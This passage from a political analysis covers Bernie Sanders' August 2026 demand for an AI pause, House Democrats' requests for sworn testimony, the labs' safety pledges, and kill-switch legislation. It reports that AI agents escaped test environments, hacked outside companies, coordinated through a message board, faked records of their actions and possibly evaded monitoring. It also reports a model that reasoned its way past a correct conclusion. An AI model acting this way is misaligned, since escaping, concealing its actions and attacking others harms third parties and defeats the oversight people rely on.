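# The Congressional and Electoral Setting of Bernie Sanders' August 2026 Demand for an AI Pause

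## The letter of August 10 and who held power in Congress

On August 10, 2026, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, wrote to the heads of three American companies that build advanced artificial intelligence: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. He asked them to pause development of more advanced AI systems and warned that the Senate would act if they did not. The same day, 19 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, to call AI chief executives to testify under oath.

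In August, Sanders was threatening action by a Congress that his side did not control. Republicans held both chambers and the presidency. The midterm elections, for the whole House and about a third of the Senate, were twelve weeks away, on November 3, and the new Congress would not take its seats until January 2027.

### What Sanders wrote

Sanders (2026) opens his letter of about 400 words with recent news. Researchers had used AI to create new viruses, a development that he writes could, in the wrong hands, lead to bioweapons that kill tens of millions of people. OpenAI had lost control of a model, which then hacked into another company's computers, and Anthropic and Meta had reported similar incidents after reviewing their own systems.

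OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Common Dreams noted that the virus study appeared in the journal *Science* on the Thursday before the letter. The study came from Stanford University, and the viruses infected bacterial cells, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sanders warns of AI disaster and calls for nationwide pause on development* (2026). The possibility that such work could lead to a weapon against people is Sanders' own inference.

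He then cites others in support. One of the hacked companies had spoken of "an unprecedented event". Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist whom Sanders introduces as the most cited living scientist in the world, had called the incidents a wake-up call. The head of the CIA had compared AI models to "digital nuclear weapons". Scientists at the AI companies had recently signed a petition about the speed of AI progress, which Sanders describes as a call for "a pause button".

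Sanders makes the demand briefly near the end of the letter: "Pause AI development. It is not too late to avoid disaster." He does not specify how long the pause would last, which systems it would cover, who would check that the companies had stopped, or what would allow them to start again. In his last sentence, he threatens that unless the three men act at once, "my colleagues and I in the U.S. Senate will". He announces no bill, vote or deadline. The Washington Examiner reported that he and his colleagues would introduce legislation pausing AI development, which is a natural reading of the threat, but the letter does not say this.

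Even so, the letter was an escalation. In March, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill to freeze construction of new data centers, which house the computers that run AI. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders told three AI CEOs to stop building* (2026) observed on the day of the letter that asking companies to stop developing AI itself goes much further.

### The three pledges

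The letter lists the companies' promises between its evidence and its demand. Each of the three companies had published a document on when it would stop work on a dangerous model. Sanders quotes accurately from each document and calls the companies' conduct "a betrayal of your own stated commitments". But all three promises were conditional, and Anthropic and Meta had rewritten theirs before he wrote the letter.

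Anthropic's commitment dates from September 2023. Sanders quotes the company as promising to pause scaling, or delay new models, whenever its ability to scale "outstrips our ability to comply with. . . safety procedures". He omits the words that follow in Anthropic (2023), "for the corresponding ASL". An ASL, or AI safety level, reflects how dangerous a model's capabilities are, and higher levels require stricter security and testing. The promise to pause therefore took effect when a model reached a given level on Anthropic's own scale and the matching safeguards were not ready.

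In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy and gave three reasons. First, tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to put in place the safeguards for the highest levels. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Semafor described the change as Anthropic dropping its pledge to pause. An Anthropic executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's version list shows three more revisions by the end of May.

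Meta made its promise in February 2025. Meta (2025) wrote that if a model reached the "critical" risk threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". A model counted as critical if it would "uniquely enable" one of the attack scenarios on Meta's list, which covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, added developers losing control of an AI system to the list as a danger in its own right. Meta announced this version on April 8 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). It also removed the phrase Sanders quotes. Meta now undertakes to continue developing a critical model "only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels". In practice that could still mean stopping, but the new wording gives Meta more discretion, and two of its executives, the chief AI officer and the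 director of alignment and risk, assign each model its risk threshold.

That leaves OpenAI, whose pledge was still in force in August. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks dangerous capabilities in three areas, which are biology and chemistry, cyber, and the ability of AI to improve itself. If a model reaches the level called Critical in any of them, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Sanders describes this as "until strong safeguards were in place", which is a little stricter than that line but fair to the document as a whole, since OpenAI elsewhere commits to having safeguards during the development of such a model. He does not mention that OpenAI may lower its own requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge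 the change, judge that it does not meaningfully raise overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

This pledge was also the one closest to being triggered. On August 7, three days before the letter, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. Roughly, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and continued the rest under closer monitoring. The company told the White House beforehand, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this might be the first time a leading lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk.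 On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model met the Critical threshold.

Oddly, Sanders never mentions Astra, the best evidence available for his claim that AI capabilities "HAVE reached a critical threshold". Without it, he offers no finding by any of the three companies that one of its models had crossed a threshold the company had set. An escape from a test is alarming and may well show that a company's safeguards are too weak, but it does not by itself meet the condition in any of the pledges.

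Sanders could have made a better case for "betrayal" by objecting that two of the companies, Anthropic and Meta, had promised to stop and then softened or withdrawn the promise as their models grew more capable. Instead he quotes the old wording as though it still bound them, which gives them an easy reply. None of the companies had replied publicly when The Next Web published its account on the day of the letter.

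### The petition and the problem of slowing down alone

The petition Sanders cites is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of the leading AI companies, published on July 28. News reports give different totals for it because people kept signing:

| Date | Signatures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 28 | 1,134 | Stan |
| July 29 | 1,171 | the petition's own page |
| July 29 | more than 1,200 | Fortune |
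| August 2 | 1,324 | Willison |

*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) puts the number of signatories at 1,134, Fortune (2026) at more than 1,200, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) at 1,324. The "more than 1,200" that several outlets printed on August 10 was true but about two weeks old, since at least 1,324 people had signed by then.

The signers are a small share of the workforce. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a tally of 1,095 signatures from the evening of July 28, about 4 percent of the some 26,000 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The headcounts came from LinkedIn, so they are rough. Anthropic's share was nearly 10 percent, OpenAI's about 3 and Google's about 2. The petition's weight comes from who signed it, including Amodei, to whom Sanders was writing, and the chief scientists of OpenAI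 and Meta. Altman, another addressee, had told reporters that OpenAI helped shape the petition's wording.

The signatories ask for something narrower than Sanders does. They want the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI research that AI systems carry out themselves. They do not ask anyone to slow down now, whereas Sanders wants the companies to stop before those tools exist.

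Their reason is that each company, and each country, is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down by itself. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, a term from game theory. Two rival companies may both prefer slowing down together to racing, but each still does better by racing, because it can win the market if the other slows and would lose the market by slowing if the other races. So both race. This could change if each could verify that the other had slowed, and if there were a penalty for not slowing, but the signatories say the world lacks tools of this sort. Anthropic had given a related argument for rewriting its own policy, that if one developer paused while less careful ones went ahead, the world might end up less safe.

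Sanders does not answer this objection. He quotes the petition's sentence about a "real risk" that AI development outruns human control, but not the passage on competitive pressure that comes just after it. The Next Web concluded that the employees' reasoning "cuts against Sanders".

The objection that a company that pauses will fall behind its rivals applies to Sanders' demand, though perhaps less than it first appears. He wrote to three companies at once, and if all three paused, none would fall behind the other two. Google would gain on all three, however, because its chief executive was not among the addressees, although its employees signed the petition. The federal law Sanders threatens at the end of the letter would meet the objection better than his demand does, because it would bind every company in the United States together. It would not bind developers in China, whose freely downloadable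 models were closing the gap with American ones, according to Axios. The United States would need an agreement with other governments to do that, and Sanders asks for none in the letter beyond his approving mention of the petition.

The summer's events also count against the bluntest form of the objection. OpenAI slowed down alone over Astra, and Altman said the breach at Hugging Face had also forced the company to pause its own model training. Companies can therefore pause some of their work when they judge the danger or embarrassment great enough. But nobody has shown that one company could stop all frontier development for months while its rivals continued, and a meaningful pause would presumably require something like that.

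### What it would have taken to pass a pause bill

A bill carrying out Sanders' threat would have faced a Congress in which Republicans controlled both chambers. The 2024 elections gave Republicans 53 of the 100 seats in the Senate. The other 47 belonged to the Democratic side, which includes Sanders and one other independent, Angus King of Maine. In the House, the same elections produced 220 Republicans and 215 Democrats. Vacancies and special elections shifted the House figures by a few seats over the following two years, but Republicans kept control.

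A bill's first obstacle is getting a vote. In the Senate, the majority leader, Republican John Thune in 2026, largely decides which bills come to the floor. In the House, the Speaker does so through the Rules Committee. House members can get around the Speaker with a discharge petition, which forces a vote once 218 members sign it. In November 2025, four Republicans joined the Democrats to force a vote this way on releasing the government's files on Jeffrey Epstein. An individual senator has less power to force a vote. Sanders has repeatedly forced votes on arms sales to Israel under an arms-export statute that lets any senator do so, but no such statute exists for AI.

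If the bill did reach the Senate floor, its opponents could keep debating it to prevent a vote. Ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes, three fifths of the whole Senate, so an absent senator helps the opponents. Certain budget bills are exempt from this rule, but a ban on developing a technology would hardly qualify. Once debate ends, a simple majority can pass the bill. Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the president. If he vetoes it, an override takes two thirds of those voting in each chamber.

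The table shows how many Republican votes a pause bill would have needed at each step. The numbers are based on the seats won in 2024 and on the generous assumptions that every member votes and that every Democrat and both independents vote yes.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic side | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End debate in the Senate | 60 of 100 | 47 | 13 |
| Pass the Senate | 51 of 100 | 47 | 4 |
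| Pass the House | 218 of 435 | 215 | 3 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 47 | 20 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | 215 | 75 |

The bill would have needed 51 votes to pass the Senate because the vice president, who breaks ties, was a Republican. With President Trump's signature, it would have needed votes from 13 Republican senators and 3 Republican representatives. Without his signature, it would have needed 20 and 75, more than a third of the Republicans in each chamber.

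On paper, the House majority was a much smaller obstacle than the 60-vote rule or the veto. A veto was likely but perhaps not certain. Axios reported on August 7 that the Trump administration was working on a process for evaluating AI models before their release, and Altman said he had talked with White House officials about the need to pace development. These facts suggest that the White House no longer treated the speed of AI development as purely the companies' business, though neither amounts to support for a pause.

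The assumption that all Democrats would vote together is the weakest part of the exercise. Sanders names no colleague who had agreed to act with him, and for each Democrat who voted no, one more Republican would have had to vote yes.

### Hearings, subpoenas and the calendar

Besides passing laws, Congress can make a company's chief executive answer questions in public. This takes far fewer votes, though Republicans had the advantage there too.

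Committee chairs, who always belong to the majority party, decide the subjects and dates of hearings. A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. In the House, a committee can issue one by majority vote, and many committees let the chair do it alone. Senate committees set their own rules, which commonly require either a committee vote or the agreement of the chair and the ranking member, the minority party's most senior member. The minority can therefore obtain a subpoena if enough majority members vote with it, but it cannot count on one. It can always hold an unofficial forum, but the people it invites don't have to attend.

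The letterhead of August 10 lists Sanders as ranking member of the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions. He had chaired the committee until January 2025, when Republicans took over the Senate and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana became chair. In March 2023, as chair, Sanders scheduled a committee vote on a subpoena for Howard Schultz, then the head of Starbucks, who had declined to testify about the company's treatment of unions. The day before the scheduled vote, Schultz agreed to appear. As ranking member in 2026, Sanders could question witnesses and propose some of his own, but he could not set the agenda or schedule a subpoena vote to press Altman, Amodei or Zuckerberg to testify. His committee was also not the obvious place for the subject, since most technology policy goes to the Senate's commerce committee, which Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, chaired.

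The congressional calendar also made quick action unlikely. Both chambers had scheduled their summer recess for that part of August and did not plan to vote again until September. Sanders used the word "now" in his warning to the companies, but the Senate could not act that soon. Once members returned, they would have a few weeks in Washington before most of them went home again to campaign.

Axios received the letter first and assessed its prospects the same day in *Sanders calls for AI development pause*. It judged that AI legislation was unlikely to win enough support in that Congress to become law, especially if a progressive like Sanders led the effort. It also credited him with shaping how some candidates talked about AI. Axios expected public pressure campaigns and messaging bills, which members introduce to state a position and draw attention, with little prospect of passing. If the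 Democrats retook either chamber, investigations and subpoenas could follow. One chamber would be enough because a committee can summon a witness without the other chamber's approval or the president's signature.

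## House Democrats' request to put AI chief executives under oath

On August 10, a group of 19 House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to ensure that House committees summoned AI chief executives to testify under oath. The committees had the power to do so, while Sanders could only write to the executives. Greg Casar of Texas and Delia Ramirez of Illinois led the group. Casar chaired the Congressional Progressive Caucus, a group of left-wing Democrats in Congress, and had first called for a hearing on July 29. Ramirez was the ranking member of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection.

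Casar's office sent two more letters that day, to Altman at OpenAI and Amodei at Anthropic. Almost all the news coverage was about the letter to Johnson, according to The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*. But OpenAI and Anthropic are the only recipients known to have replied.

### The request and who signed it

Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) ask the House to immediately schedule open hearings where the chief executives of the largest American AI companies would testify under oath and independent experts would speak about the technology's dangers. The signatories want to know what caused the summer's incidents, in which AI models under test broke into other organisations' computers. They also want to know what failures "or potential negligence" at the companies led to the incidents, and what regulation would prevent more of them. They write that Congress has "completely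 failed" to respond to the threats from AI.

The House Democrats also write that AI threatens to displace millions of workers, and that AI chief executives have themselves predicted unemployment on a scale not seen since the Great Depression. Including job losses made the request broader than an inquiry into a security failure, and probably harder to assign to one committee, since different House committees handle cybersecurity and employment.

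No executive is named in the letter, though MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported it as a request to hear from Altman and Amodei. The signatories describe only the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, but their phrase "the largest AI companies" could equally include Meta and Google.

Besides Casar and Ramirez, the signatories were Yassamin Ansari and Adelita Grijalva of Arizona; Ro Khanna of California; Jesús García of Illinois; April McClain Delaney of Maryland; Stephen Lynch and Jim McGovern of Massachusetts; Rashida Tlaib of Michigan; Nydia Velázquez of New York; Valerie Foushee of North Carolina; Summer Lee of Pennsylvania; Joaquin Castro, Jasmine Crockett and Sylvia Garcia of Texas; Becca Balint of Vermont; Jennifer McClellan of Virginia; and Eleanor Holmes Norton, the delegate for the District of Columbia. Norton cannot vote on the House floor. The other 18 made up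 about 8 percent of the 215 Democrats elected in 2024.

At least a dozen of the 19 signers belonged to the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and seven held posts in it. Casar was its chair, García was its whip, and Khanna, Ramirez and Tlaib were vice chairs. Ansari and Balint each led one of its task forces. But even if all 19 signers were members, about four fifths of the caucus's nearly 100 members did not sign.

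The number of signatures on the letter to Johnson understates the support for hearings. The signatories of the letters to OpenAI and Anthropic also said that Congress must hold oversight hearings, and 12 Democrats who had not signed the letter to Johnson signed at least one of those. They included Pramila Jayapal of Washington, Casar's predecessor as caucus chair, and Angie Craig of Minnesota, who is well to Casar's right. Altogether, 31 House Democrats signed a call for hearings that day.

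None of them asked for a pause. Sanders' letter and the letter to Johnson appeared on the same day and cited some of the same incidents, but they made quite different demands:

| | Sanders letter | Speaker letter |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg | Speaker Johnson |
| Demand | A pause in developing more advanced AI | Open hearings with AI chief executives under oath |
| Who could grant it | The three companies | Republican leaders and committee chairs |
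| Timing | At once, with no end date | "Immediately", with no date |
| Threat if refused | Action by the Senate, with no bill named | None |
| Direct effect on AI development | A halt | None |

The signatories of the letter to Johnson do not specify which regulation they want, so a member who thought a pause reckless could still have signed it. The signatories also needed far less from Congress than Sanders did, because a hearing requires only one willing chair and no new law.

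The part of the three House letters closest to Sanders' demand is a question to both companies about AI that could "recursively" improve itself, meaning AI that helps build better AI, which then does the same. The signatories ask whether the companies will keep pursuing it before they have safeguards to prevent another escape.

### What the companies answered

Casar and Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, led the letters to OpenAI and Anthropic. Twenty-nine members signed the OpenAI letter, and 22 of them also signed the Anthropic letter. Both letters set a deadline of August 24 and asked the companies to publish the logs, the detailed records of what the AI agents had done.

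The letter to OpenAI, which the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) published in full, has 23 numbered questions, many with several parts. The members ask when the agents got out, when OpenAI noticed, and whether Hugging Face noticed first. They also ask how often OpenAI's models had reached the open internet without permission during training or testing. Reuters had reported that monitoring systems were disconnected in some earlier tests, and that an agent had left notes on how others could escape OpenAI's constraints. The members ask about each such case, and separately ask whether the models themselves had disabled or evaded monitoring.

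One of the members' questions concerns OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which Sanders also quoted. The members write that in February 2026 OpenAI released a model it rated as high risk for cybersecurity, without the safeguards the framework prescribed against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). OpenAI's reason was that the model lacked long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without supervision, but the company had admitted that same month that it had no robust tests for this ability. Its agents later spent more than four days at large on the internet. This point is stronger than Sanders' charge of betrayal because the members identify a specific condition in OpenAI's policy that the company may have misjudged.

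The letter to Anthropic has 17 numbered questions. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations' systems from test environments. Irregular, the outside firm running the environments, had left them connected to the internet. The members ask why neither firm noticed, and how one model had "tried and failed" to get real money.

The members also challenge Anthropic's explanation. The company classed the incidents as operational failures rather than alignment failures because, it said, its models wrongly believed the internet in the tests was simulated. The published evidence for that belief seemed to be the models' written reasoning, but the members point out that Anthropic's own research had found that such reasoning often omits what actually drives a model's behaviour. They therefore ask whether the company had tested the belief in other ways, such as by examining the models' internal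 activity or rerunning the tests under changed conditions. The answer matters because a better test environment could prevent mistaken attacks on real companies, but a model that attacks them knowingly is dangerous in any environment it can escape.

Anthropic replied on the day of the deadline and OpenAI a week late, on August 31. Neither released its logs. On September 2 Casar told both companies that their responses were "insufficient" and gave them until September 15 to answer in full.

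OpenAI had referred the members largely to published material. It cited its talk at a security conference, its August 26 report, technical reports by Hugging Face and the software company JFrog, and an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofit research groups. In the reply his office published, Casar objects that the outside investigators had only six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13. The agents had been using message boards since May.

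The investigators found a more serious incident than OpenAI had first described. According to Casar's summary, roughly 1,200 agents coordinated through an improvised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Agents faked records of their actions, and none alerted a human. OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, but the tests continued both times.

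OpenAI did offer one commitment, saying its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). For the time being, alerts went to researchers and security engineers, who paused the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026).

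In its reply, Anthropic described an incident in which Mythos 5, one of the three models, was about to publish a malicious software package. The company wrote that the model "correctly identified" that this would be a real attack if its environment were real, but then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". Casar responded, in the letter his office released, that a model able to reason its way past a correct conclusion was exactly what the members had been worried about. Anthropic had run follow-up experiments on the models' beliefs but gave few results. It also did not say how often in the past year its models had acted outside their permitted limits during internal use. Casar counted most of the questions as not fully answered.

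Some of his complaints are stronger than others. Neither company said whether it would guarantee that nothing similar would happen again, but no company could honestly give that guarantee. There may also be decent reasons to withhold raw logs, since they could contain working methods of attack. OpenAI's failure to answer plain questions of fact is much harder to excuse. These included how many times its models had got onto the internet, how it had classified the models under its own framework, and whether it had told the police or any government agency. In a footnote, OpenAI mentions "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but does not say how many there were or describe them.

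In this second round Casar also moved a little closer to Sanders. He noted that OpenAI had held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards, and he asked whether Anthropic would hold "comparable training runs or deployments" until METR had finished reviewing its incidents. However, he was asking only about a temporary delay at one company.

Casar could not compel the executives to answer. They had good reason to prefer a letter to sworn testimony, because an incomplete letter to representatives acting without a committee carries much less legal risk than a false statement under oath, which can be perjury.

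### Why the request depended on Johnson

The majority party sets committee agendas and normally controls subpoenas, so the Democrats needed at least one willing Republican. House rules let any three members of a committee request a special meeting, but if the chair declines, only a majority of the committee can call it.

Any Republican chair whose committee had authority over the subject could have called a hearing without Johnson, though The Next Web's headline said that only he could make one happen. Gizmodo's *House Democrats Want Tech CEOs to Testify Under Oath* pointed out that the Speaker cannot subpoena witnesses himself. Committees do that, and the signatories seem to have understood this, since they ask Johnson to "work with the committees of jurisdiction". But a chair is unlikely to open a prominent inquiry against the Speaker's wishes, and the chairs of several relevant committees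 had already joined Johnson in a public position on AI.

On March 20, when the Trump administration released a framework for AI legislation, Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise issued a joint statement with the chairs of the energy and commerce, judiciary, and science committees, which appears in the House Judiciary Committee's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026). They promised a national framework that would give companies "much-needed certainty", protect consumers and children, and help the United States "beat China in the global AI race". They did not mention the risk of developers losing control of an AI system.

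Johnson elaborated four days later at a forum for lawmakers and technology investors. He said America would win the AI race if government resisted "the siren song of control" and industry acted as a "patriotic partner". *Johnson says US will win AI race* (Elkind, 2026) reported that he wanted one set of national rules to replace differing state laws, and safeguards that would not burden the market with "red tape". He also wanted to keep the technology in the hands of the United States and its allies.

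On June 3 Johnson met Altman, who was in Washington to lobby against proposals that would require companies to get federal approval before releasing a model. Altman instead wanted the Commerce Department to have more money and scientists to test models. Johnson called it a "very good, productive meeting" and said they had discussed what a "light touch" framework should look like, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. Semafor reported that Altman was also due to meet Sanders and the Democratic leaders of both chambers that day.

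On the same day, Johnson told reporters that House Republicans were about to publish a framework that "does not over-regulate and stifle innovation" but also protects people from harm. Representative Jay Obernolte of California had led the work. His proposal would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* called this one of the proposal's most controversial features. Johnson was therefore open to some legislation, which could include safety rules. But he wanted the industry to agree to those rules, and an adversarial hearing would have done little to secure that agreement.

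The China argument behind this position is that rules slowing only American companies could let Chinese developers take the lead, just as a company that slows down alone could fall behind its rivals. Altman made a version of this argument before a Senate committee in May 2025. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.*, described his audience as "largely friendly and deferential".

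The argument has real force against a pause by American companies alone, and some force against compulsory approval before release, depending on how long approval takes. It has very little force against a hearing, because an executive who spends a day answering questions does not slow anyone's research. Republicans might reasonably have feared that a hearing would build support for stricter rules, or that public testimony would reveal security weaknesses to foreign rivals. Committees can deal with the second problem by hearing sensitive evidence in private.

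The friendly reception in 2025 also suggests that a hearing under Republican chairs might have disappointed Casar. An executive under oath does not necessarily face hard questions, and a chair could have devoted much of the session to talk of winning the race. But Democratic members would have had their own time to ask questions, and they had 40 numbered ones ready.

President Trump gave Johnson no reason to change course. On August 7, the Friday before the letters, Trump said lawmakers wanted to regulate the AI industry "out of business", Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters in *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*.

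### Where Republicans did cooperate

Two other efforts in the House that summer had Republican support. On July 31, ten days before the letter to Johnson, Andy Ogles of Tennessee, the Republican chairman of the cybersecurity subcommittee, and Ramirez, its senior Democrat, wrote to Altman to request a briefing on the Hugging Face attack. They announced the request on August 3 in the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026).

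The request came from Ogles and Ramirez, the two leaders of one Homeland Security subcommittee, though news reports credited it to the full committee. They asked how OpenAI's models had got past their safeguards and why the company had not caught them sooner. They also warned that safety restrictions can stop defenders from using AI models to investigate an attack, a problem not raised in the other letters.

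A briefing is much less than Casar wanted. It usually takes place in private and without an oath, and a company can send technical staff instead of its chief executive. But a chairman had signed this request, and he might be able to take stronger action if it was refused.

In the other effort, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. The same day, a bipartisan group of six House members proposed a separate bill to make developers of the most powerful models undergo independent security audits.

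The *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026) would require the largest AI companies to keep the technical ability to cut off a model's users, stop the model from running, or shut it down completely. The rules would apply to companies that offer others an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The Department of Homeland Security could revise these definitions every year.

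Companies would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. The term includes an AI system interfering with a lawful shutdown, hiding its abilities or actions from monitoring, or pursuing goals its developer did not intend. It also includes unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.

After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could determine that such an incident had occurred and order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown. The company would have 48 hours to ask him to reconsider but would have to obey in the meantime. If he did not decide within five days, the request would fail. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days. Violating the emergency provisions would cost up to $20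 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million.

The bill would let the government switch off a system that had gone wrong, but it would not pause AI development either, because its listed powers cover running models and access to them, not training new ones. Moran could support it while saying that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should". Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group that backed the bill, said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". He replied to the argument about China that customers would trust and buy systems that their makers could control.

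The sponsors' best argument was that the government lacked clear power to act. The Commerce Department had recently had to use an export law to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The sponsors also cited an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down. This general support does not show how voters would view an order to turn off a product they used every day.

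The bill also may not cover the OpenAI attack, although its sponsors presented it as a response to that attack. It covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents had escaped from a structured test. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. The government could have argued that the test ended once the agents reached the open internet. That argument has some support, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers would surely have disputed the point. It is also unclear whether the bill would apply to the unreleased model involved in the attack, because it covers companies that make the technology in question available to others.

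The gap probably exists because Lieu's draft is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. An amendment of a line or two could close it, but a committee would first have to take up the bill. Lieu said on August 6 that Congress needed to pass the bill "this year", but it was still in committee on September 2.

### No testimony by December

Johnson's spokesman had not responded to MeriTalk's requests for comment by August 12, and Johnson does not appear to have replied publicly to the letter since. No chief executive of an AI developer, excluding AI chipmakers, appears to have testified before either chamber between August and early December. Johnson could refuse the request without procedural consequences because the letter set no deadline and a Speaker has no duty to answer such letters.

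Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri led the first formal investigation by a Republican. Unlike Casar, he had a chairmanship, of a subcommittee on disaster management, but he too began with a letter. In September he gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions and hand over records, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. He called the company's decision to continue testing after it had detected problems "reckless", which was very close to Casar's complaint.

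## Whether the Senate was ignoring Sanders

Sanders' letter drew no more public response from Senate leaders than Casar's drew from Johnson. On August 12, Salon published, as commentary, an article by its nights and weekends editor, Alex Galbraith, headlined "Bernie Sanders' AI warnings are being ignored in the Senate". Galbraith opens by comparing Sanders to Helaena Targaryen, a character in the television series *House of the Dragon* who foresees disasters but whom nobody in power listens to. He writes that her only sin was "being right too early and too often".

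Galbraith's comparison of Sanders to a television prophet implies that Sanders is right about AI and that senators were not listening to him. Nobody could check the first claim in August 2026, but the second is easier to check. Sanders' letter and his threat of Senate action are on the record, but the claim that senators ignored him is Galbraith's own judgment, and the comparison is not evidence for it. Better evidence would be the number of senators who cosponsored Sanders' AI bills, any hearings or votes on them, and any public replies from Senate leaders.

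The letter is a poor test of whether the Senate was ignoring Sanders, because it was two days old when the article appeared and the Senate was in recess. But by then Sanders had been warning about AI for at least ten months.

### Sanders' campaign before the letter

In October 2025 Sanders, as ranking member of the health, education, labor and pensions committee, released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. In December he endorsed a national moratorium on building data centers. Davidson (2025) writes in *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* that he was probably the first member of Congress to do so. In February, after Denver's mayor had announced a moratorium for the city, Sanders recalled in his office's *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction* that people had at first seen the national moratorium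 as "a radical, fringe and Luddite idea".

In a Senate floor speech on February 25, Sanders warned of mass unemployment, of children who turn to chatbots for company, and of a "real chance" that humans could lose control to AI (Congressional Record, 2026). He said that Congress was "way, way behind where it should be", and that he knew of no one there seriously discussing what would happen to workers if the jobs disappeared. He promised a bill to stop the development of new AI data centers.

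No senator answered Sanders. The next speaker, Bernie Moreno of Ohio, asked to move on to routine business, and the next statement in the Record is Majority Leader Thune's tribute to a retired football kicker. This illustrates Galbraith's article well, but it is weak evidence that the Senate was ignoring Sanders, because senators usually speak one after another, often to a nearly empty chamber, and seldom respond to each other.

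In a March 23 letter, Sanders (2026) next asked Cassidy, his committee's chair, to hold a hearing with testimony from Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that Bezos wanted to raise $100 billion to buy factories, and Sanders wrote that Bezos's goal was to replace the workers with robots. Sanders wanted to know whether those workers would get severance pay and keep their health care. Cassidy does not appear to have scheduled the hearing.

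On April 29, Sanders held a public event at the Capitol, which he could do without a chair's permission. The panelists included Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. Two Chinese scholars joined online, Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance. All four agreed that warnings such as Geoffrey Hinton's were not overstated, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. Sanders said there had been "no serious discussion" of the threat in the Senate. Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* reported that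 the audience was largely congressional staff and progressive activists, so the event did little to change that.

### The data center moratorium bill

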